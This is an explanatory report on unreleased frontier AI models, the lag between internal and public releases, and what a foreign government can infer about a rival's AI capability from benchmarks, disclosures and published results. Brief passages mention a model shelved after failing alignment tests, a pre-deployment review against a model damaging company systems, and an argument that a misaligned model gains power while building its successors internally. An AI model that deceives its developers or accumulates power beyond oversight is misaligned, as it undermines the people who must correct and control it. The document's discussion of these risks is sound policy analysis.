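# Unreleased AI models and the assessment of another state's AI capability

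## What an unreleased model is and why outsiders cannot test it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The companies that train such models, most of them American or Chinese, sell access to some, publish others for anyone to download, and keep others to themselves. An internal model is one that only the developer's staff, and perhaps a few invited testers, can use. A government assessing a rival's AI capability usually starts with the rival's public products, which may be months behind the models the rival's engineers already use. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) described even American policymakers as "flying blind" about the capabilities emerging inside American companies, and a foreign ministry has less information than they do.

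### From training to release or retirement

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds a neural network a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that text well. In post-training, the developer shapes this predictor into an assistant that answers questions, carries out tasks and declines certain requests. During training, engineers save copies of the model, called snapshots or checkpoints, and test them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes this practice in *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its published report on the model's abilities and risks. One of the saved versions, which Anthropic calls "helpful only", has no safeguards, and the company uses it in some tests for dangerous capabilities.

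Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that made it, for example to write code or run research. It can start before training ends. Anthropic's staff made increasing use of successive snapshots of one 2026 model during late-stage training, according to a passage quoted in the legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). With Mythos Preview, the company for the first time held a 24-hour review before opening an early version to wide internal use, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems.

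The developer may then give the model a limited or a public release. In a limited release, it gives access to selected outside partners, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. In a public release, it sells the model as a service or publishes it as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Some models get neither kind of release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release. Such models are apparently routine, since the company told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

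In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) treated internal deployment as a governance problem in its own right. They predicted that companies would use a growing number of their best systems only internally, possibly for the systems' whole working life. They defined internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object to the word "exclusively" because many models that do sensitive work inside a company are also sold to the public, and giving a model too much autonomy carries the same dangers whether or not it is on sale. They would keep "unreleased models" as a separate category. This separation is useful to anyone assessing a foreign developer,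 because internal deployment concerns what a company does with a model, while the assessor's difficulty is with models that outsiders cannot access.

### Release lag and internal lead

Release lag is the time from the start of a single model's internal deployment to its public release. It is easy to confuse with a developer's internal lead, which is how many months of progress separate its best internal model from its best public one at a given date. To express this lead in months, analysts need a capability index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score for comparing models over time. They also need an estimate of how fast the developer's scores rise.

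In a hypothetical example, a developer's new models gain two index points each month. Model A, which scores 100, enters internal use on 1 January. One model's lead over another, in months, is the difference between their scores divided by two.

| Date | Event | Best model inside | Best public model | Internal lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Company releases A | A (100) | A (100) | none |
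| 1 May | B enters internal use | B (108) | A (100) | 4 months |
| 1 August | C enters internal use | C (114) | A (100) | 7 months |
| 1 September | Company releases B | C (114) | B (108) | 3 months |
| 1 December | D enters internal use; company retires C | D (122) | B (108) | 7 months |

Model A has a release lag of three months and model B a lag of four, while the internal lead varies between zero and seven months. In August the lead exceeds both lags because two models newer than the public one are still unreleased. Model C has no release lag because the company never releases it, but it determines the lead from August until December. An analyst can compute an average release lag only from released models, so the average excludes C.

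Companies also sometimes hold back models that add little. Alongside Model 2, Anthropic described a "Model 1" that it did not expect to deploy widely even inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises it as broadly similar to models that Anthropic already offered. Such a model barely changes the lead, however long it stays unreleased.

The starting date is less clear in practice than in the table. For OpenAI's GPT-4, Stix and colleagues count six months of internal availability before release, whereas Redwood Research, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, counts about seven months from the end of pretraining. Both figures are reasonable, but only the first is a release lag.

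### Why the internal version can do more

On 1 April the invented developer has no lead, because its staff and the public use the same model. This is a simplification, since identical parameters can produce quite different results depending on the system around them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares internal and public deployment along six dimensions.

| Dimension | External deployment | Internal deployment |
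|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Refusal training, content filters, usage restrictions | Reduced safeguards, "helpful-only" versions, ability to run code and launch training runs |
| Access | Metered and logged, through fixed interfaces | Staff can change instructions and tools; AI systems can call on other AI systems |
| Applications | Customer services, at a distance from sensitive data | AI research, analysis of user data, company strategy |
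| Visibility | User reports, outside research, press coverage, competitors' scrutiny | Only what the company chooses to disclose |
| Boundaries | Discrete products with stable versions | Continuous modification, with no natural point for a check |
| Accountability | Public criticism, which often leads to fixes | No outside pressure |

Anthropic's June 2026 release is a well-documented example of the first row. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one set of weights released in two configurations, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 has automatic filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter triggers in the consumer applications, an older and weaker model answers instead; programmers who connect directly get a refusal by default. Fable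 5 therefore scores about the same as the older model on cybersecurity tests. A foreign laboratory running such tests would learn which subjects Anthropic had restricted, but it would have to rely on Anthropic's published Mythos 5 scores to judge the model's real skill in them. *Anthropic upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos to 5.1* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the company kept this arrangement for version 5.1 in September.

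A second difference is computing time, because a company can give its own researchers a computing budget per task that few customers would pay for. A model that can work longer on a problem, or attempt it many times and keep the best attempt, solves harder problems with the same parameters. Charnock and colleagues argue that this can raise a model's effective capability well beyond what its training alone would suggest, so they want developers to disclose what share of their internal computing goes to internally deployed models.

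An internal system may also be able to read the company's private codebase, write experimental code and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the developer's servers. In 2025, Stix and colleagues found no public evidence of what access companies gave their internal systems, and much of their account was conjecture. Companies have since disclosed somewhat more. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), for instance, reports heavy internal use of Mythos Preview for coding, data generation and other autonomous work. Neither Kwon and Casper nor Stix and colleagues measure how many months of progress these advantages are worth, so an estimate of the internal lead based on index scores alone is probably too low by an unknown amount.

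### Reasons for holding a model back

Safety work explains part of the delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further iteration before it released GPT-4, according to Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks had exposed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, so it suspended access and wrote new tests. The company later paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs, according to Constellation Research in *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.

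Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it concluded that broad access could help attackers as well as defenders. The model could independently find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the company to withhold it.

Cost is also a reason to keep a model internal. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to train a large base model, find it uneconomical to serve, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Competitors with access to the large model can distill it too, which is a further reason not to release it.

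The reason for withholding a model that matters most to rivalry between states is the model's value as a research tool. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a company that can automate their work may gain more by using the model than by selling it, while also denying competitors its help. Only 20 participants gave Field and colleagues a clear answer on this point. Ten expected companies to keep models capable of such research internal, and four expected public release. Anthropic takes a middle course with Fable 5, selling the model but filtering out requests for help in building competing ones. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up developers who have weaker safeguards, though competitors lose the help whatever the motive.

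A government might forbid or delay a model's release, and ordinary regulation can mildly discourage it. Kwon and Casper observe that legal obligations apply mainly when a company offers a system to outsiders, so releasing a model may bring duties that using it internally does not.

Field and colleagues heard that the need for revenue, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting about capabilities make it harder to keep a model secret. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, says that companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing, largely because of competition, so employees learn about new capabilities only slightly earlier than anyone else. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is weak evidence against this. Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks but a smaller jump than Mythos Preview had been, as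 SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

### What a foreign observer can and cannot test

Anyone with an account can examine a public model. A foreign laboratory can ask it their own questions, reword them, compare its scores with those of other models, and study where it fails. The laboratory can also run open-weight models on its own machines and retrain them. *Open-weight models*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Epoch needed no permission to find this out because the model's weights are public.

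Outsiders cannot question an internal model, so they cannot test it independently or study its failures first-hand. They can compare its scores with those of other models, as Epoch AI does for released models, only if the developer publishes them, and they must then trust the developer's choice of snapshot, test conditions and computing time. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders have trouble confirming what a company reports about its internal models, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can hold them to their published safety commitments. This argument depends on a regulator with authority over the company, and a foreign government has no such authority.

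Outside testers sometimes get access to unreleased models. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticized companies in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) for developing models in secret and announcing them only on release. A year later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning that the models write out before answering. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company could redact its own non-public information and could drop out silently before approving anything for publication. A tester may also receive a checkpoint that differs from the model later released to the public, as the blogger miclchen cautions in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had access because the companies agreed to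 it, and a rival state is unlikely to get the same access.

Secrecy is only part of the problem, because Stix and colleagues suggest that developers themselves may discover what a system can do by using it. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this. Even if a foreign government obtained all of a company's internal test results, they could be missing things the company would learn a month later.

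A public model therefore gives only a lower bound on what its developer can do. A government that relies on public models needs to find out how large the difference between internal and public models is, what evidence reveals it when direct tests are impossible, and how it affects agreements between states. The effect on agreements depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is complying. Suppose two governments agree to keep AI below some level of capability, and each checks the other by watching what its companies release. The detection delay, the time between a breach and the first sign of it visible to the other party, is then at least as long as the release lag of the offending model. If the company never releases that model, watching releases will not expose the breach.

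## How far released models lag behind internal ones

Companies announce when they release a model to the public but seldom say when their own staff began using it. For 2026, Claude Mythos Preview has a known start date for internal use, while most other models have only a date by which they must have existed. The resulting lags run from weeks to a few months. It is harder to establish how much capability a lag of that length hides.

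### The dated record

GPT-4 is the usual example of a long lag. According to miclchen's list of testing dates, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test the model in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. Anthropic held back its first Claude model even longer. The company says it trained that model in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began offering it to customers only around the time of GPT-4's release. Both models date from before the chatbot market was crowded, so they are poor guides to the lag in 2026.

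Anthropic's staff received the first early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the company's system card. Selected partners received the model on 7 April, a lag to limited release of 42 days. Four months after internal use began, Anthropic had still not released it to the public, and the company went on to build newer models in the same class. The lag to public release cannot be calculated because the public never received the model.

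The lag can also be measured by capability rather than product name. The public first got a model about as strong as Mythos Preview on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, 105 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began. Anthropic released a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to trusted partners the same day. The wait was longer for cybersecurity, because Fable 5's filters block requests in that area.

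The public lost access to Fable 5 after three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, the German broadcaster DW reported. Anthropic disputed the order but had to take the models offline, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). By 1 July the public had been without the model for 19 days, and had waited 127 days for lasting access to a model of roughly Mythos Preview's general ability.

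A suspension of this kind affects the internal lead but not the release lag, which for Fable 5 had already ended on 9 June. On 13 June Anthropic still had the Mythos 5 weights, while its customers were back to Opus 4.8 and other older models. A government can therefore create an internal lead overnight, even when no one has trained a new model.

The US government intervened more mildly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and did so before release. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that it was starting small at the government's request. It released the model fully on 9 July, after the Trump administration had approved the release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed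 off* (2026). OpenAI's staff must have had the model before the preview started, so its release lag is at least 13 days.

Such delays may become routine. In June President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to set up a framework under which companies could voluntarily show the government powerful new models for up to 30 days before a broader release, Fortune reported. A company that used the whole period would have a release lag of at least 30 days, plus the time it spent on its own testing beforehand. The US government would also see these models up to 30 days before foreign governments could.

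In August OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Someone following only the released products would see a normal succession of versions with one number missing.

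| Model | In use or testing inside the company | Limited release | Public release | What the dates give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April | none | 42 days to limited release |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | before 9 June | 9 June (Mythos 5) | 9 June (Fable 5), offline 12 June to 1 July | 19 days offline |
| GPT-5.6 | before 26 June | 26 June | 9 July | lag of at least 13 days |
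| Anthropic's Model 2 | by 15 July | none | none planned | no lag |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | by 18 August | 1 September (Mythos 5.1) | 1 September (Fable 5.1) | lag of at least 14 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | by 28 September | none | none, shelved | no lag |

### Minimum lags from outside testing

When a company doesn't disclose the starting date, the dates of outside tests can partly replace it. A company has a model before outside testers do, and its own staff have almost always used it by then, so the time from the testers' first access to public release is a minimum for the release lag. The blogger miclchen took most of the access dates below from system cards and testers' reports. An AI model researched the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual entries may be wrong.

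| Model | First dated outside access | Public release | Minimum lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | about 10 weeks |
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
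| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 18 August 2026 or earlier | 1 September 2026 | 14 days |

The last row involves a small inference. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model over ten business days. The release fell on a Tuesday, so METR's access began on 18 August at the latest.

These minimums are loose because the length of a test depends on the company's launch schedule as well as the model's age. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch, which Anthropic called "fairly short notice". Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Both testers became involved near the end of a process whose start date is unknown.

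Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of evaluation. If companies followed this, the minimum would rise to four weeks, which only GPT-4o and GPT-5 reach in the table. The actual lags might stay the same, since a company could invite the testers earlier.

The release lag for Mythos 5.1 also has a rough maximum. The model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the most recent information in its training data, is June 2026. A finished version is very unlikely to have existed before June, so the lag was three months or less. This limit applies only to the finished model, because staff could have worked with early snapshots before the company added its latest data. A range of two weeks to three months is still useful, since the developer gave no starting date in its account of the release.

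### Model 2 and the CoBench test

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 on 14 August 2026, in a risk report covering its models and actions up to 15 July. The information was already a month old when it was published, and Model 2 was older still. Staff used the model to write code, carry out long tasks and generate training data. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic deployed it in parts of the company with better controls before opening it to wide internal use. In its system card of 1 September, Anthropic confirmed that it still had no plans to release the model.

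Most of what outsiders know about Model 2's ability comes from CoBench, a test that Anthropic built from its own engineering history. Each problem is a fault that its engineers once solved. The model receives the company's codebase, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood at a past date, and must find the fault's root cause. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified, which the tested model cannot see. CoBench therefore tests diagnosis in one company's systems, but not choosing a research direction or designing a new training method.

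Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. The test leaves out tasks that Mythos Preview completes reliably, as Mowshowitz notes, so the scores reflect performance on harder tasks. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff entirely would score at least 85%, and perhaps much more. Model 2 scored about 22 points below that minimum.

Mythos 5 scores below its predecessor, Mythos Preview. This is odd, because Anthropic described Mythos 5 in June as the most capable model it had trained, and it was modestly ahead of Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests. The selection of problems probably does not explain the result, because leaving out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage.

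A similar reversal occurred in September, when Mythos 5.1 scored a little below Opus 5 on a slightly larger set of CoBench problems, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic tentatively attributed this to Mythos 5.1's tendency to run shorter investigations within the same token budget (the limit on how much text a model may process), but doubted that such effects had changed the score much. One possible explanation for Mythos 5's result is that it had the same tendency, though this is conjecture. Its training may also have favoured skills that customers want over debugging inside Anthropic, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

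CoBench can put two models of similar ability in the wrong order by several points. Model 2 scored 12.5 points above Mythos 5 but only 8 above Mythos Preview, so an analyst who compared it only with Mythos 5, the newest released model, would overstate the advance on Anthropic's earlier best.

### The difference in index points and task scores

Model 2's advantage is smaller on Anthropic's capability index, a version of Epoch AI's published index that the company maintains using internal test results. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with about one month of progress.

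The scores in Anthropic's September system card allow a rough check. Mythos 5, released on 9 June, scored 159.46, and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, scored 161.98. Opus 5 scored 160.73, and Anthropic published its system card on 24 July, about halfway between those releases. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the score rose by 2.52 points in 84 days, or about 0.9 points a month. At that slower rate, 1.5 points correspond to a little over a month and a half. Neither conversion is precise, because the differences are small compared with the uncertainty of the scores. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 alone runs from 156.30 to 165.46.

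If Model 2 was 1.5 points above Mythos 5, then Mythos 5.1, at 2.5 points above Mythos 5, had probably caught up with Model 2 on general ability by 1 September, less than seven weeks after the closing date of the risk report. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each report. It is also weak evidence about Anthropic's own research work, for which Model 2 may have stayed ahead. Mowshowitz guesses that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic did not train it in a broad range of general skills, and presumes that it was several releases ahead for internal purposes. The second claim is stronger than the evidence, which is mainly Anthropic's remark that Model 2 was a smaller jump than the very large one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That remark is consistent with a much smaller jump.

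Older tests cannot show how far public models lag behind internal ones. Anthropic had relied on comparing its models with humans on automated research tasks, but its recent models exceed the best human results on many of them. The August report, as quoted by Axios, conceded that these tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Two models that both reach the top of a test look equal even if one is far better. Anthropic did not run these tests for Mythos 5.1.

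On tests where models can still improve their scores, the gap depends heavily on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a benchmark table comparing Fable 5.2 with earlier models, including Opus 5.5, which Anthropic already offered when it introduced Mythos 5.2. Shortly before that release, Anthropic's staff had Fable 5.2 while its customers were using Opus 5.5.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Difference |
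|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 3.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific work) | 74.6% | 58.7% | 15.9 points |
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 2.1 points |
| RoboDojo Sim (simulated robotics) | 64.9% | 39.4% | 25.5 points |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (office work, Elo rating) | 1785 | 1800 | −15 Elo points |

A foreign observer who knew only Opus 5.5 would have been nearly right about the unreleased model's ability in computer use but badly wrong about its ability in robotics. The public model scored slightly better than the unreleased one in the last row, which uses an Elo rating based on comparing models' work in pairs. An average over all five rows would hide the areas where a rival state might most want warning.

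METR examined Mythos 5.1 before its release and concluded that it was probably more capable than the public models of the time. Its largest lead in the tests was on speeding up the training of a small language model, a task where success is easy to measure. It did markedly better on this task than Fable 5 and Opus 5, although METR thought Anthropic might have optimised its models for tasks of this type. The model still performed below expert level at open-ended research and at rating philosophical and conceptual arguments.

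### Models missing from the averages

Leaving unreleased models out of an average release lag can change the result considerably. Suppose a company puts five models into internal use. It releases two after two months and two after three months, and the fifth is still unreleased after nine. The average lag of the four released models is 2.5 months. The fifth model's lag will be at least nine months, so the average over all five will be at least 3.8 months, or undefined if the company never releases the fifth.

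Statisticians call the fifth model a right-censored observation because they know only the minimum for its lag. The median handles such cases better than the average. In the example, the median is three months whether the company releases the fifth model tomorrow or never releases it. But a median exists only if more than half of the models are eventually released. Given how many exploratory versions Anthropic trains, a median over all its models might not exist either. An analyst would do better to count only models that staff use widely, which would include Model 2 and exclude Model 1.

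A related bias can make lags appear to shrink. Of the models that entered internal use in October 2026, only those with lags of about two months or less can have reached the public by early December, and the slower ones are still missing from the data. Lags plotted by the date internal use began would therefore fall towards the present even if companies had changed nothing. To avoid this, an analyst has to compare groups of models over the same length of time after they entered internal use, for example by the share of each group that was public after three months.

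A second problem is that the record contains only what companies disclose, which could bias the lags in either direction. Companies may publish a starting date when a case is unusual. Anthropic gave the date for Mythos Preview while describing its first review before internal deployment, and the long wait for GPT-4 was evidence of OpenAI's caution. Disclosed lags might therefore be longer than typical ones. But the record omits models that companies keep entirely secret, and those have the longest waits.

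Anthropic also redacted from the public version of its August report many of the measures it uses to track how much AI speeds up its own research, because it considers them sensitive. Even so, it discloses enough for outsiders to know about Model 2. Comparing developers by their known unreleased models would therefore make the most open company look the most secretive, since a developer that published no such report would appear in the same table with no hidden models.

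### How the rate of progress changes what a lag hides

The same number of weeks can conceal very different amounts of capability. If a developer's best internal model improves at a steady rate, and staff get each new model as soon as it is ready, then on the day of a release:

capability gap = rate of progress × release lag

The gap is measured in index points, the rate in points per month and the lag in months. The first row below uses an invented lag of three months and the rate that Mowshowitz's conversion implies, 1.5 points per month.

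| Rate of progress | Release lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points a month | 3 months | 4.5 points |
| 3 points a month | 3 months | 9 points |
| 3 points a month | 1.5 months | 4.5 points |

If the rate of progress doubles while the release lag stays at three months, the capability gap between released and internal models also doubles. The company would have to halve the lag to keep the gap the same. An observer who tracked only dates would see three months in both of the first two rows and might conclude that nothing had changed. If the rate doubled halfway through the three months, the gap would be 6.75 points, with 2.25 from the first half and 4.5 from the second.

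The formula gives the gap on the day of a release, when it is smallest. The gap then grows until the next release, because the public model doesn't change while the internal one keeps improving. If the internal model improves by 1.5 points a month, each model has a lag of six weeks, and releases are six weeks apart, which is close to Anthropic's pace between June and September, the gap grows from about 2 points just after a release to about 4 just before the next one. Two foreign agencies with identical methods could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of two if one did its work a few weeks later.

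Progress also comes in jumps, so the formula needs an extra term. Mythos Preview spent 42 days inside Anthropic before its limited release. At 1.5 points a month, the company would have gained about 2 points in that time, but Mythos Preview was an advance worth several months of ordinary progress. Anthropic now regards it as a one-time event that raised the trend line without making it steeper. An outsider who applied the average rate during those six weeks would have severely underestimated the gap between released and internal models. A short lag means a small gap only if no such jump occurs during it.

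Anthropic's safety policy sets a risk threshold at a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress caused by AI itself. In September the company said that AI had still not caused such a doubling, but added that its indicators are delayed and that it would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration. The August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, treats a doubling as an early warning of a period in which automated research produces the equivalent of a thousandfold or larger scale-up within a year. In such a period, even a two-week lag would make public models nearly useless as evidence about internal ones.

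The lag and the rate of progress may also affect each other. Anthropic believes that its internal use of recent models has been a key factor in maintaining its current pace, so a longer lag could raise its rate relative to competitors that don't have those models. But if a company stops training while it tests a finished model, the lag lengthens without widening the gap, because the company's rate of progress is close to zero.

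### Whether the difference is small or growing

The argument that released models lag only slightly behind internal ones rests on competition and on Anthropic's numbers. Redwood Research's view that competition keeps delays short fits the rapid releases of summer 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 within twelve weeks. Model 2, the strongest unreleased model the company has described, was about a month ahead on the general index. Each of the government's restrictions lasted less than three weeks.

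*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from the AI Futures Project (the group that wrote *AI 2027*), best states the opposing concern. It argues that well-meant safety measures widen the gap because they delay a model's release without restricting its development or internal use. Its examples are Mythos Preview, the controls on Fable 5, the restriction of GPT-5.6, and laws that attach duties to release, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they deploy a frontier model publicly. The controls on Fable 5 are a partial exception because, according to the post, they may also have delayed internal deployment.

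The post recommends against delaying releases unless development and internal deployment slow down as well. For models close to automating AI research, it would prefer public release before internal research use, which would make the release lag zero or negative. It argues that a misaligned model gains most of its power while building its successors inside the company, and that a long delay leaves the rest of society unprepared. The post acknowledges that early release could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that competitors could use the model in their own research or train on its outputs. It describes this help to competitors as plausibly the largest drawback.

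The post is stronger as an argument about incentives than as evidence of the lag's size. It identifies new reasons for delay, but it measures only one case, Mythos Preview, and does not track gaps over time. Its four-month figure also treats Mythos as wholly unavailable, although the public had briefly had access to Fable 5, a model of similar general strength. The government delays in June were new, but they do not yet amount to a trend.

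The known lags between internal and released models have become shorter since GPT-4. Whether the gap in capability has also shrunk depends on the rate of progress. A fall from six months to six weeks is a fourfold reduction, so the gap has grown if progress is now more than four times as fast as in 2023. Outsiders cannot do this calculation properly because the disclosed figures do not include a comparable index score for GPT-4's successor prototypes in early 2023.

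One to four months is a reasonable working range for Anthropic's internal lead in 2026. The lower end comes from Model 2's index score and the upper end from the wait for lasting public access to a model like Mythos Preview. The lead over what the public could use was longer in cybersecurity, because Anthropic restricted the skill itself. The range also assumes that Anthropic had nothing much stronger than the models it described. OpenAI's known dates mostly give minimum lags and would support only a looser estimate. These dates all come from American companies, so applying the range to a Chinese developer would be guesswork.

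## Published results and anonymous test models

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that wrote it. If no public model could have produced the proof, its developer must have a better unreleased model. To conclude this, an analyst has to know that the model did the work and that public models would have failed, and checking the proof does not establish either point.

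### The 2025 Olympiad score

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Contestants sat the 2025 papers on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on X that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the contestants did, without internet access or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. Three former medallists hired by OpenAI graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score. OpenAI published the proofs.

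The public could not use this model. OpenAI released GPT-5, a different model, on 7 August. At the end of August, Delaney and Acharya still expected the Olympiad model to stay unreleased for months.

The score is good evidence because other people wrote the problems after OpenAI had trained the model. The exam also has a fixed number of problems, so OpenAI could not quietly drop the one its model failed. However, it could have said nothing if the model had done badly. On 21 July, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an internal version of Gemini Deep Think. The contest's graders marked Google DeepMind's proofs but not OpenAI's.

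### Timing the first public match

An analyst can also use a result like this to estimate the internal lead roughly. The analyst records the date of the result, decides what would count as equalling it, and finds the first date on which a public model does so. For the Olympiad score, the count starts on 19 July 2025. The dates below are release dates, except for the preprint date in the first row.

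| Date in 2025 | Public system | Result on the 2025 problems | Days after 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a checking program written by outsiders | Five of six, with hints on two | 2 |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Bronze level, in Google's own test | 13 (no match) |
| 7 August | GPT-5 alone, choosing from 32 attempts | About 38% of the points | 19 (no match) |
| 27 November | DeepSeekMath-V2, open-weight | Five of six | 131 |

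The first row comes from *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (Huang and Yang, 2025). Their program made the model repeatedly draft a proof, search it for errors and revise it. In the first version, they also told the model which method to try on two of the problems. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the contest, so if this result counts as a match, the public already had a good enough model on 19 July and the lead was zero. If a match requires a system that its own developer had brought to gold level, the lead was 131 days (4.3 months), slightly longer than the upper end of the range for Anthropic in 2026.

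The longer figure better describes what an ordinary customer could do. A foreign government with good engineers should give more weight to the shorter one, since it could have written such a program itself. OpenAI may also have run its own model inside a similar program, in which case comparing it with a public model that had none would exaggerate the lead.

The dates introduce errors. OpenAI's model could presumably solve such problems before the contest, so the count starts late and the wait looks too short. A public model may be good enough for weeks before anyone tests it, which makes the wait look too long. By November the problems and their solutions had been online for four months, and a new model could have learned from them. The 131 days also end with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so they measure how long the public waited for a matching model from any company. OpenAI's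 lead over its own public models ends when it first releases a model that matches the result. In a later version of their paper, Huang and Yang report that GPT-5 solved five of the six problems when run in their program, which would put that match at 19 days.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

Many websites and devices prove their identity with digital signatures based on elliptic curves, a kind of equation. The US standards body NIST published recommended curves in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a 160-bit number called a seed for each curve without explaining where the seeds came from, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a hidden weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had derived the seeds from a joke phrase about a pay rise.

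In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude where the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from, without mentioning the phrase, and it found the answer in under 30 minutes (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*). The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock.

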